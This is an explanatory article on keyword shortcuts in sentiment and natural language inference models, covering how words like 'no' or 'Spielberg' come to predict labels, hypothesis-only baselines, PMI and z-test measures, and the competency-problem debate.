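# Keyword shortcuts in sentiment and entailment models

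## What is a keyword shortcut?

A keyword shortcut is a learned rule that makes a language model more likely to choose a particular label when a certain word, the keyword, is present, regardless of how the text uses it. Researchers have studied these rules mostly in sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive or negative, and in entailment models, which label a pair of sentences according to whether one follows from the other. The keyword can be a common word such as "not" or something more specific, such as a film director's name.

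Tianlu Wang, Diyi Yang and colleagues (2021) give an example from sentiment classification in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*. A reviewer grants that "Spielberg is a great spinner of a yarn" but complains that "this time he just didn't do it for me", and the classifier labelled the review positive. Wang and colleagues attribute the error to the director's name, which often occurred with the positive label in the training data. They may well be right, but the sentence also contains "great", and a single error can't show which word caused it.

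The entailment example comes from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018). The first sentence is "Enthusiasm for Disney's Broadway production of The Lion King dwindles", and the second is "The broadway production of The Lion King is no longer enthusiastically attended." According to the dataset, the second follows from the first. The model, then the best of its type on that dataset, output "contradiction". Naik and colleagues list this among the errors caused by strong negation words, here the "no" in "no longer". A strict reader might say the second sentence doesn't definitely follow, since dwindling enthusiasm has not yet gone, but nobody who understood both sentences would say they contradict each other.

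### The two tasks and their datasets

Sentiment classification takes one text and returns one label. In the datasets that matter here the text is a film review or a sentence from one, and the label is positive or negative. (Some versions of the task add a neutral class or a finer scale.)

SST-2 is the two-label form of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee had collected from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes. Socher and colleagues split each sentence into its grammatical phrases, 215,154 in all, and had three people rate every phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive.

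The IMDB dataset holds 25,000 whole reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. Reviews with a score of 4 out of 10 or lower are labelled negative, those with 7 or higher are labelled positive, and those in between are left out. According to the notes to *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011), no film appears in both halves, so a model gains little by memorising words peculiar to one film, such as its title or the names of most of its characters. A model can still exploit words that many films share, such as the name of a prolific director.

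In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Zhao Wang and Aron Culotta (2020) use "IMDB" to mean Pang and Lee's single sentences, from which SST-2 was built, not the long reviews of Maas and colleagues.

Natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognising textual entailment, is the task of labelling the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is false given the premise, and "neutral" if the premise does not determine whether it is true or false.

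The Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 sentence pairs, gave the task enough data to train neural networks. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, used photo captions as premises and asked about 2,500 crowd workers to write the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption, without the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The workers therefore knew the label before they wrote each hypothesis.

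Both captions have to describe the same scene; otherwise, few pairs would be contradictions. "The man is sleeping" contradicts a premise about a man inspecting a uniform only if it is the same man at the same moment. Readers mostly agreed on the labels. Bowman and colleagues collected four more labels for about a tenth of the pairs. At least three of the five labels matched for 98% of these pairs, and all five matched for 58%.

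MultiNLI (MNLI) uses the same three labels but covers a wider range of text. Its premises come from ten sources, including transcribed speech, fiction and government reports, according to *GLUE* (Alex Wang, Amanpreet Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark of nine language-understanding tasks that includes both MNLI and SST-2. MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs and two test sections: a "matched" one with the same kinds of text as the training data and a "mismatched" one with other kinds. The Lion King pair comes from this dataset. Adversarial NLI (ANLI), from 2020, also uses these labels, but the people writing its hypotheses tried to make a trained model get them wrong.

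### Fine-tuning, prompting and the test set

Most of the work on keyword shortcuts concerns fine-tuned encoders. An encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa first learns general patterns of language from a great deal of unlabelled text (pretraining). Fine-tuning then continues the training on the labelled examples of one task and adjusts the model's weights θ so as to make the average error small:

minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

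Here xᵢ is the i-th training text, yᵢ is its label, f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's output, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label. The penalty depends only on the output and the label, so a weight setting that gets the label from the meaning of the review and one that gets it from the director's name lower the sum equally well wherever both give the right answer.

An older and simpler kind of classifier makes it easy to see what a keyword shortcut is mathematically. Logistic regression on word counts computes

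P(positive | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ θ_w x_w))

where x_w is the number of times word w occurs in the text and θ_w is the weight that training has assigned to it. A keyword shortcut is then just a large θ_w on a word that expresses no sentiment. Zhao Wang and Aron Culotta (2020), in a follow-up, *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, found such a weight on "free" in a classifier for reviews of Kindle books. Many negative reviews contained the word, in sentences like "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", so the classifier treated it as a bad sign and went wrong on positive reviews that contained it. In an encoder the effect of a word varies with the words around it, and there is no single number to look up. Researchers have to infer the rule from what the model does, or estimate each word's contribution by indirect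 methods.

In prompting, the user gives a large language model an instruction in ordinary language, often with a few labelled examples, and the model continues the text with a label. When the prompt includes examples, this is called in-context learning. Because prompting does not change the model's weights or train it on the task's dataset, any misleading association must come from the examples in the prompt or from what the model learned earlier. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys this newer setting and describes shortcuts in much the same terms, as "simple, non-robust decision rules".

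For a long time the usual way to judge a model was its accuracy on a test set from the same source as the training set. Write P(X, Y) for the joint distribution of texts X and labels Y, which specifies among other things how often each word occurs with each label. An in-distribution test has

P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y)

and an out-of-distribution test has

P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y).

When training and test data come from the same distribution, a word that goes with a label in training goes with it equally often in the test, apart from chance. For instance, *CausalSent* (2025) reports that an IMDB review containing "love" has an 18.4% higher chance of being positive. A classifier that relies on the word will benefit from this in the test half much as it did in the training half.

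A classifier can rely on a keyword shortcut and still score well on a test set. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test reviews mention a certain director, and that 45 of those 50 are positive. A classifier that labels all 50 positive and makes no mistakes on the other 950 gets 5 reviews wrong and scores 99.5%. If the director then makes a bad film that receives 50 negative reviews, the same classifier gets all 50 wrong. Wang and Culotta use a bad new Spielberg film to make the same point.

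A same-source test can contain traces of a shortcut. The five misread reviews are in it, and Naik and colleagues found the Lion King pair among the errors on MNLI's own development set. The average score hides the shortcut because a handful of exceptions barely change it and are counted like any other mistakes.

Testing a model on new genres does not necessarily expose a keyword shortcut. The best model that Naik and colleagues tested scored 74.2% on MNLI's matched development set and 74.8% on the mismatched one. The mismatched set's premises come from new kinds of text, but crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both sets to instructions, so any habits they had will appear in both. A test can expose a rule about a word only if it changes how often that word appears with each label. Stress tests do this on purpose. Naik and colleagues took the term from engineering, where it means running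 a system beyond its normal load to find out where it fails.

When Wang and Culotta tested an ordinary sentiment classifier on reviews that people had lightly edited to reverse their sentiment, its accuracy fell by between 10% and 37%. This drop shows that something the classifier had learned did not carry over to the edited reviews, but it does not show that a particular keyword was responsible.

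### Shortcut learning and its four kinds

Keyword shortcuts are a form of shortcut learning, defined here as in a 2022 survey by Mengnan Du, Fengxiang He and colleagues, *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*. (Its "large language models" are mainly encoders with fewer than a billion parameters, small by 2026 standards.) They sort the features a model can pick up from text into useless, robust and non-robust ones. Robust features belong to the meaning of the text and still predict the label when the source of the data changes. Non-robust features come from biases in the training data. They help on test data from the same distribution but fail outside it, and attackers can exploit them. Shortcut learning means that a model relies heavily on non-robust features and fails to learn the robust ones.

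In the Lion King pair, the robust feature would be the relation between dwindling enthusiasm and an audience that no longer comes with enthusiasm, while the non-robust feature is the mere presence of the word "no".

A model may use a keyword and still have learned a lot about meaning, in which case the keyword decides the prediction only when the other evidence is weak. Mengnan Du and colleagues write as though the models they survey have mostly missed the meaning, saying that such models have to some extent "solved the dataset rather than the underlying task". Their evidence is that BERT-base, a standard small encoder, loses more than 20% of its accuracy on out-of-distribution tests of language understanding. That is a large loss, but it is consistent with a model that uses both keywords and meaning.

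The survey describes four kinds of bias that give rise to shortcuts:

- Lexical bias: certain words occur far more often with one label than with the others. NLI models, for example, tend to output "contradiction" whenever a negation word such as "never" or "no" appears.
- Overlap bias: the cue is how much two texts have in common. A reading-comprehension model may look for the passage words that also occur in the question and get the answer from there.
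- Position bias: the cue is a place. If the answers in the training data always sit in, say, the third sentence of the passage, a model can learn to pick the third sentence.
- Style bias: the cue is the manner of writing, independent of what the text says.

Keyword shortcuts are lexical shortcuts, meaning that they depend on which words are present. They are easy to confuse with overlap shortcuts, especially since the usual term for the latter in NLI is "lexical overlap". An overlap shortcut depends on whether the premise's words reappear in the hypothesis, regardless of which words they are. The two kinds of shortcut can favour opposite labels. The Lion King sentences share most of their content words, which would favour "entailment", but the model output "contradiction".

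Mengnan Du and colleagues say that lexical bias consists mainly of low-level words: negations, numbers, and stop words such as "is" and "do". This fits NLI better than sentiment, where shortcuts such as "Spielberg" and "free" are content words. Both kinds of word seem to work as shortcuts in the same way, by co-occurring with a label, so "keyword" here covers both.

*Less Learn Shortcut*, by Yanrui Du, Jing Yan and colleagues (2022), is also cited as "Du et al. 2022", but it is a different paper from the survey by Mengnan Du and colleagues, which supplies the general definition and the four kinds. It reports new experiments and counts "biased words", which its main analysis defines as words that occur in at least three training examples, at least 80% of which have the same label. Yanrui Du and colleagues study how models learn from these words and propose a training method that gives less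 weight to the examples containing them. Most of their analysis is about matching questions in Chinese, where the model must decide whether two questions mean the same thing, rather than sentiment or entailment. They also count biased words in SNLI, MNLI and a set of Chinese reviews, and test their training method on all three.

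## How do single words come to predict the label?

In the entailment datasets, words predict labels largely because of how people wrote the hypotheses. The crowd workers knew which label they were writing for, so their habitual ways of making a sentence false appeared in the contradictions and hardly anywhere else. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, use the term "annotation artifacts" for such patterns, which predict the label without being part of the task. Reviewers, by contrast, were not asked to write a positive or a negative text, and most of the correlations in reviews come from the films and books they were writing about.

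### Hypotheses written to order

Williams, Nangia and Bowman built MNLI by nearly the same procedure as SNLI, as they describe in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). The 387 annotators read lines from the source texts and wrote one sentence per label for each line. The instructions differed more than the task, since SNLI's used one example, about two dogs in a field, while MNLI's had five versions for different genres, each with its own examples.

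The quickest way to make a sentence false is to negate something. Williams and colleagues print six randomly chosen pairs from MNLI. Two are contradictions, and both use negation. In one, "Met my first girlfriend that way" became "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". In the other, the hypothesis begins "No one noticed".

A writer can produce a true sentence by repeating the premise with less detail. A guitar becomes an instrument, a dog becomes an animal, and an exact number becomes "some" or "at least". A sentence that might be true needs a detail that the premise leaves open, such as an adjective ("tall", "sad"), a superlative ("favorite") or a reason. Gururangan and colleagues found these habits, along with negation, in the SNLI hypotheses for one premise, in which a woman with bamboo sticks to sell is talking to two men on a loading dock. In the entailed hypothesis, the woman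 and the men become "at least three people". The neutral one adds a reason for the selling, "to help provide for her family". The contradiction uses negation, with the woman "not taking money" for the sticks.

Nothing in the task discouraged this. Bowman and colleagues added a warning to SNLI's FAQ after noticing a few workers reusing the same sentence for many captions, but a worker could follow that rule and still write a new sentence about somebody sleeping every time. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the workers were trying to produce hypotheses quickly, which is plausible, though they infer it from the finished sentences rather than from watching anyone write.

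### Guessing the label without the premise

If the label depended only on how the two sentences relate, a model that saw just the hypothesis could do little better than always guess the most common label. The three labels are nearly equally common, so that guess would be right about 35% of the time. Gururangan and colleagues tested how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label by training fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that represents a text by its words and two-word sequences, on the hypotheses without their premises.

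In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test at about the same time. Their classifier was a neural network that reads the words in order.

| Test data | Commonest label | fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | Neural network (Poliak and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
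| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

So a classifier can correctly label two thirds of SNLI and more than half of MNLI without the premise. The neural network scored only two or three points higher than fastText, which suggests that most of the clues are in the choice of words and short phrases. Accuracy is lower on MNLI than on SNLI, perhaps because MNLI mixes genres. It is about the same on both sections of MNLI, as one would expect if the clues come from the writing task and not from the source texts. Researchers still use the test. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applies it with ELECTRA, a pretrained encoder.

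Poliak and colleagues then tested their model on ten datasets, and on six it clearly beat the score from always guessing the most common label. They grouped the datasets by origin. In "elicited" datasets (SNLI and MNLI), people wrote hypotheses to fit a label. In "judged" datasets, people only labelled pairs from elsewhere, and in "recast" datasets, a program converted material from another task. The model beat the most-common-label score by 35 points on SNLI, 20 on MNLI, and between 0 and 7 on most of the others.

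The exception is a recast dataset called SPR, where the model gained 21 points and beat the best published result for models that read both sentences. Its hypotheses include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". Anyone can tell which is true without a premise, so the model was probably using knowledge about the world learned in training. In another recast dataset, FN+, the clue seems to have been grammar. A program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements often made the sentence ungrammatical. Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of 50 hypotheses the model had correctly accepted as entailed were grammatical, compared with only 20% of 50 it had correctly rejected. A high hypothesis-only score therefore shows that the hypothesis contains clues to the label, but those clues need not be keywords.

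For SNLI there is better evidence that the shortcuts come from asking people to write hypotheses to fit a given label. The judged dataset MPE also consists of captions for Flickr photos, but its hypotheses are simplified versions of captions that people wrote only to describe a picture. On MPE the hypothesis-only model scored 42.4%, exactly what it would have scored by always guessing the most common label. The model also had much less to learn from, because MPE has only about 10,000 pairs and SNLI has more than 550,000. But the word counts also support this explanation. In SNLI the leading words have at least 80% of their occurrences under one label, while most of MPE's leading words have between 50% and 67%.

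### Measuring how strongly a word goes with a label

Those percentages come from the simplest measure, the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

In the SNLI sample that Poliak and colleagues counted, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" are in contradictions. "Tall" occurs 44 times, 93% of them in neutral examples, and "instrument" occurs 20 times, 90% of them in entailment examples.

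Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they had nothing to do with each other:

PMI(w, l) = log [ p(w, l) / ( p(w) · p(l) ) ]

Here p(w, l) is the share of hypotheses that contain the word and have the label, p(w) is the share that contain the word, and p(l) is the share that have the label. A PMI of zero means that the word says nothing about the label. Since p(w, l) / p(w) is just p(l | w), the formula can also take this form:

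PMI(w, l) = log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

With three labels of equal size, p(l) is 1/3 and the PMI is log(3 · p(l | w)), so PMI and p(l | w) rank words in the same order.

They also share the weakness that a word seen only three times can easily get a perfect score. Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100 to every count before computing the PMI (add-100 smoothing). An invented example shows the effect. It has 300,000 hypotheses, 100,000 for each label, and three words that lean towards contradiction, with their remaining occurrences split evenly between the other two labels. The logarithms are natural.

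| Word | Hypotheses with the word | Contradictions among them | PMI | PMI with 100 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" | 900 | 840 | 1.03 | 0.85 |
| "sitting" | 9,000 | 4,500 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| "hibernating" | 3 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.02 |

For "nobody", the plain calculation is log(3 × 840/900) = log 2.8 = 1.03. "Hibernating" gets log 3 = 1.10, the highest score possible, on the strength of three sentences. After smoothing, its counts for the three labels are 103, 100 and 100. That is close to an even split, and the score falls almost to zero. "Nobody" goes from 840, 30 and 30 to 940, 130 and 130, and now comes first. "Sitting" hardly moves. Smoothing in this way favours words that are both lopsided and reasonably common, which are the ones a classifier can gain from. (The z-statistic, a measure of how far a count departs from chance, handles rare words on a different principle.)

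By this measure, the five strongest words for entailment are "outdoors", "least", "instrument", "outside" and "animal" in SNLI, and "some", "yes", "something", "sometimes" and "various" in MNLI. "Tall", "sad", "first", "favorite", "popular" and "because" are associated with neutral, and negations such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" with contradiction.

Some of the words that predict contradiction in SNLI are not negations. "Sleeping" is among the strongest, and Poliak and colleagues also found "asleep" and "sleeps" near the top of their list. The premises mostly describe people doing things that a sleeping person can't do. Similarly, "naked" contradicts any description of a person's clothes. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the frequency of "cat" in contradictions to the many photos of dogs.

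No single word appears in much of the data. "Outside" occurs in 8.0% of SNLI's entailments, and "because" occurs in 4.1% of MNLI's neutral hypotheses. The most common of MNLI's five leading contradiction words occurs in only 7.6% of its contradictions. A classifier has to combine many such clues to reach 67%. Length is another clue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

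### Did the example in the instructions prime the writers?

Gururangan and colleagues noticed that SNLI's instructions to workers contain several of these clues to the label. The sample entailment for a caption about two dogs, "There are animals outdoors", uses two of the five words most associated with entailment (one of them in the plural) and leaves out the number of dogs. The neutral sample adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". They think the example probably primed the workers.

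The example about two dogs given to SNLI's writers may have led them to use words such as "outdoors", but no group wrote SNLI hypotheses from a different example, so we can't compare the results. "Outdoors" is also an obvious word to use for a photo taken outdoors. MNLI's writers had other examples and still used negations for contradiction, vague words for entailment and "because" for neutral, so these general habits don't depend on the two-dog example, even if particular words do.

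Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, later gave SNLI's instructions, with small format changes, to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. The models clearly copied some words from the prompt's example. Capitalized "There" predicts entailment in the sentences from GPT-4 and Mistral, and two of Llama's strongest neutral words, "Someone" and "catch", come from the prompt's neutral example. "There" is not among the words that give away the label in the human-written data, so people seem to have copied the example less literally.

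Labels were much easier to predict from the hypotheses written by models than from those written by crowd workers. A hypothesis-only BERT scored 72% on SNLI and between 86% and 96% on the three imitations. A simple classifier that counted only ten words scored above 60% on each imitation, but on SNLI it barely did better than always guessing the most common label. The word "swimming" appears in roughly a third of GPT-4's contradictions, while "sleeping" appears in about 3% of those in SNLI.

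Part of the reason must be that about 2,500 people have more varied habits than one model answering the same prompt tens of thousands of times. But the models' habits overlap with people's. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences, well above its score on SNLI itself. The three models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt and did not filter the output, so newer models with better prompts might show these habits less. Labelled training data written by a language model is still worth checking for words that predict the label.

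### Easy and Hard test pairs

A classifier can exploit these words, but this does not prove that ordinary NLI models, which see both sentences, also do so. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an Easy set, containing the pairs that fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a Hard set containing the rest. They trained three of the strongest NLI models of the time on the usual training data and scored them on each set. The best of these models was DIIN, a neural network that compares the words of the two sentences.

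| Model and test data | Full | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM, SNLI | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM, SNLI | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN, SNLI | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| DIIN, MNLI matched | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| DIIN, MNLI mismatched | 76.5% | 86.8% | 64.4% |

Each model scored more than 20 points lower on Hard than on Easy. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts in the hypothesis and that the field had overestimated its progress.

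The second conclusion is safer than the first. A model that scores 86.5% on the full set does score much lower on the pairs that require the premise. But the Hard pairs may be hard for more than one reason. fastText is likely to get a pair with a doubtful label wrong, and so is any other model, whether or not it uses keywords. Doubtful labels are fairly common in SNLI, where annotators were unanimous on only 58% of the relabelled pairs.

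A model that ignored the premise and learned only what fastText learned would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. DIIN scored 72.7% on Hard, so it must have been using the premise a great deal. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), cited by Proebsting and Poliak, later found that NLI models do take the premise into account even where they could do well without it. The results on the split are consistent with a model that uses both the premise and the cues fastText learned, but they don't show how much weight it gives each.

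### Reviews

Sentiment has no equivalent of the hypothesis-only test. A review is a single text, so researchers can't withhold a part that the model should need to predict the label. Instead, a person has to judge whether a word predicts the label for the wrong reason.

Wang and Culotta trained a logistic regression classifier on 10,662 sentences from film reviews. The words with large positive weights included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", as expected, but also "animated" and "spielberg". Those with large negative weights included "boring" and "failure", but also "heavy" and "seagal", after Steven Seagal, an actor known mostly for martial-arts films. "Seagal" had a larger negative weight than "failure".

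They then had two annotators sort strongly weighted words into genuine and spurious. A word counted as genuine if one would expect it to help decide the label, all else being equal. The annotators agreed on 96% of the words, although researchers dispute whether genuine and spurious words can be separated in general. Of the words they labelled for film reviews, 174 were genuine and 90 were spurious. For reviews of Kindle books, 100 were genuine and 119, more than half, were spurious.

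Most of these words name the work's maker, genre or subject. They correlated with the label because of how those kinds of films were received, so the correlation would hold in a fresh sample of reviews from the same years. The correlation for "nobody" in SNLI, by contrast, came from a quirk of data collection.

Chance probably adds more words to the list. Wang and Culotta mention spurious words that occur in only 20 positive texts and a few negative ones. If half of all texts are positive, a word unrelated to the label that appears in just five texts has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing only in positive texts or only in negative ones. A collection of reviews contains thousands of rare words, so some will look like strong predictors by chance.

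In their follow-up, Wang and Culotta report a subtler case, in which "film" goes with high ratings in their IMDB data and "movie" with low ones. The two words mean the same thing and neither is a judgement, but the classifier gave "movie" a weight of −0.236, about as large in magnitude as the +0.231 it gave "good". Wang and Culotta don't explain the difference. Perhaps people who take cinema seriously write "film" and also choose films they expect to like.

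Many IMDB reviewers also give a much more direct clue by typing their score into the text, as in "4/10" or "3 out of 10". In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) found such expressions in at least 12% of the reviews, spread evenly over both labels and over the training and test halves. IMDB's labels come from the reviewers' scores, so a typed score is practically the label itself. A human reader would be right to use it too, but a model can learn to read the score and ignore the rest of the review.

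Ebert and colleagues showed that a fine-tuned BERT does use these scores. They took 2,500 test reviews that the model had classified as negative, estimated how much each word or symbol had mattered to the prediction, and grouped the reviews by the five that mattered most. In one group, 5% of the total, the leading items were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", and 98% of the reviews contained a typed score. When they grouped the reviews by PMI instead, the best group they could find had only 12% with a typed score, hardly more than the 10% in the whole sample. PMI measures each word separately, and "3" also occurs in positive reviews, so it is a weak predictor unless "/10" follows it.

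## When is a predictive word a shortcut rather than evidence?

"Terrible" predicts a negative review because it helps make the review negative. "Spielberg" predicts a positive one, even though naming the director doesn't praise the film. Most people see the difference at once, and Wang and Culotta's two annotators agreed on nearly every word they sorted. Defining the difference is harder, and researchers' definitions conflict over some of the most studied keywords, including "not".

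Wang and Culotta explain it by substitution. A word is genuine evidence if putting another word in its place would be likely to change the label. They couldn't run that experiment on every word, so they searched their data for sentences with similar wording around a different word. A positive sentence beginning "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matched a negative one beginning "it's rare to see a movie that", which counts in favour of "refreshing". For "spielberg" they found a sentence about a film "under the direction of kevin", and both sentences were positive. The method is rough, because the matched sentences come from different reviews and may differ in other ways. ("It's rare to see a movie that" could easily begin high praise.)

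Substitution gives a clear answer for names, but a less clear one for words whose effect depends on the sentence. Wang and Culotta point out that "joke" is positive in "always tell funny jokes" and negative in "This movie is a joke". If context can reverse a word's effect, perhaps no word is evidence on its own.

### The competency argument

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, accept that conclusion. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, carries any information about the label. With K labels, this means that for every word w and label y

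p(y | w) = 1/K

They argue that language understanding is a problem of this kind. "Amazing" can appear after a negation, in a metaphor or as sarcasm, and a competent reader gets the sentiment from how the words combine. If "amazing" correlates with positive labels in a dataset, that reflects how often people use the word positively. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, so "amazing" is no better as evidence of sentiment than "cat" or "Spielberg".

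This is less extreme than it sounds, because Gardner and colleagues grant that a program for sorting real reviews should use the word "amazing". But they want to find out whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment, and a word that gives away the answer makes that harder to test.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that the argument also applies to combinations of words. Their example is a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorise the four pairs and then get "not very good" wrong, because it contains "very good". If a word is spurious because some context could make it misleading, then so is a pair of words, and so on up to whole texts, which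 leaves a model nothing to learn from.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that understanding language requires default meanings, because much of the context is usually unstated. By that reasoning, someone who hears only that a film was "amazing" should guess that the speaker liked it, and change the guess if the speaker turns out to be sarcastic. This seems right, and it suggests that the competency condition works better as a standard for some tests than as a description of language.

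### Biased sampling and the z-test

To show how correlations get into a dataset, Gardner and colleagues imagine a pool of texts that meets the competency condition, with two labels. A person draws texts from it to build a dataset. Whenever a text contains the word w and has the label that the person doesn't associate with w, the person throws it back with probability r and draws again. Among texts containing w, all those with the favoured label survive, but only a share 1 − r of the others do, so the favoured label's share becomes

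p(y | w) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The share is 50% at r = 0, 67% at r = 0.5, 91% at r = 0.9 and 100% at r = 1. The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't bring the share back to 50%.

Gardner and colleagues model dataset bias as if writers drew sentences from an unbiased pool and rejected some of them. SNLI wasn't written that way, and they say that they are modelling the outcome of human bias, not its psychology. The model fits crowd workers who use "nobody" when they need a contradiction. It fits reviews less well, because people used "amazing" mostly as praise before anyone collected a dataset. In the unbiased pool, "amazing" would have to be equally common in positive and negative reviews, which is not how people write reviews.

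The model leads to a test of whether r is zero for a given word:

z = (p − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share we would expect if the word carried no information about the label. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so z is how many of these deviations p is from p₀.

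Two words from the Chinese question-matching data that Yanrui Du and colleagues analysed show what the test adds. The word for "float" occurs in 5 training examples, all with the label "different meaning". The word for "handy" occurs in 35, of which 33 have the label "same meaning". Taking p₀ = 0.5:

"float": z = (1 − 0.5) / √(0.25/5) = 0.5 / 0.224 ≈ 2.2

"handy": z = (0.943 − 0.5) / √(0.25/35) = 0.443 / 0.0845 ≈ 5.2

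Seeing a word with the same label in all five of its examples is weaker evidence that the two are related than seeing this in 33 of 35 examples. A fair coin comes up heads five times out of five once in 32 attempts, but it gives 33 or more heads in 35 tosses only about once in 54 million. Unsmoothed pointwise mutual information would still rank "float", the word with five out of five, first.

The dataset has a vocabulary of 58,230 words, so some could correlate with a label by chance. Gardner and colleagues allow for this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm (here 1%) by the number of words tested. For this vocabulary, z would have to exceed about 5.1, so "handy" passes and "float" does not. A word that occurs n times, always with the same label, gets z = √n when p₀ is 0.5, so it would need about 26 occurrences to pass.

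Yanrui Du and colleagues' own rule, which requires only three occurrences, classifies both words as biased, along with 27% of the vocabulary. Many of those words must meet the rule by chance.

The value p₀ = 0.5 is a simplification, because 58% of the training pairs have the label "same meaning". With the real proportions, z is 2.6 for "float" and 4.3 for "handy". "Handy" still ranks above "float", but it no longer exceeds the strict threshold. The formula also relies on an approximation that is accurate only when n is large. With p₀ = 0.5, it implies a chance of about 1.3% for "float", but the exact figure is 1 in 32, or 3.1%.

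At the other extreme, very common words get a high z from a slight imbalance. Suppose a word occurs in 90,000 hypotheses and 35% of them are neutral, instead of the expected 33.3%. Its z is 10.6, twice that of "handy", though seeing the word hardly changes the odds that a hypothesis is neutral. When Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, with p₀ = 1/3, "for" and "to" had the highest scores for neutral. A large z means that a correlation is almost certainly real, but the correlation may still be weak.

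Weak correlations may still affect a model. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to an ALBERT model fine-tuned on SNLI, leaving the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model assigned the label a higher probability when given the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. But one-word inputs are very different from real sentence pairs, and Gardner and colleagues concede that the model may treat the same words differently in context.

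### Would changing the word change the label?

The z-test can't separate "Spielberg" from "terrible" because it only measures how often words and labels occur together. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, also asks what would happen if the word were different. Suppose that in "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A label is counterfactually invariant to a word when changing that word never changes the label.

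Eisenstein compares this idea with the competency condition in a toy language. Every sentence names a food, then has a plain or negated verb, then an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious" or "the sushi wasn't disappointing". Half the sentences are positive. Three numbers control the rest:

- α sets how much the writers favour pizza over sushi. The share of pizza sentences that are positive is (1 + α)/2, so α = 0.6 gives 80%.
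- β₊ is the share of positive sentences with a plain verb ("was delicious"). The others negate a bad word ("wasn't disappointing").
- β₋ is the share of negative sentences with a plain verb ("was disappointing"). The others negate a good word ("wasn't delicious").

If β₊ is 0.95 and β₋ is 0.80, then 95 of 100 positive sentences and 20 of 100 negative ones contain a good adjective. Of the 115 sentences with a good adjective, 95 (83%) are positive. Of the 25 sentences with a negated verb, 20 (80%) are negative. Both kinds of word predict the label, although the writers are only using ordinary language.

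The food carries no information about the sentiment only if α is 0, the verb only if β₊ = β₋, and the adjective only if β₊ = 1 − β₋. All three conditions hold only if α is 0 and both βs are one half, so that people say "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". People don't talk this way, and a larger grammar would add more such conditions. Even in this balanced language, changing "was" to "wasn't" would reverse the sentiment. We therefore can't infer whether a word affects the label from whether it predicts the label.

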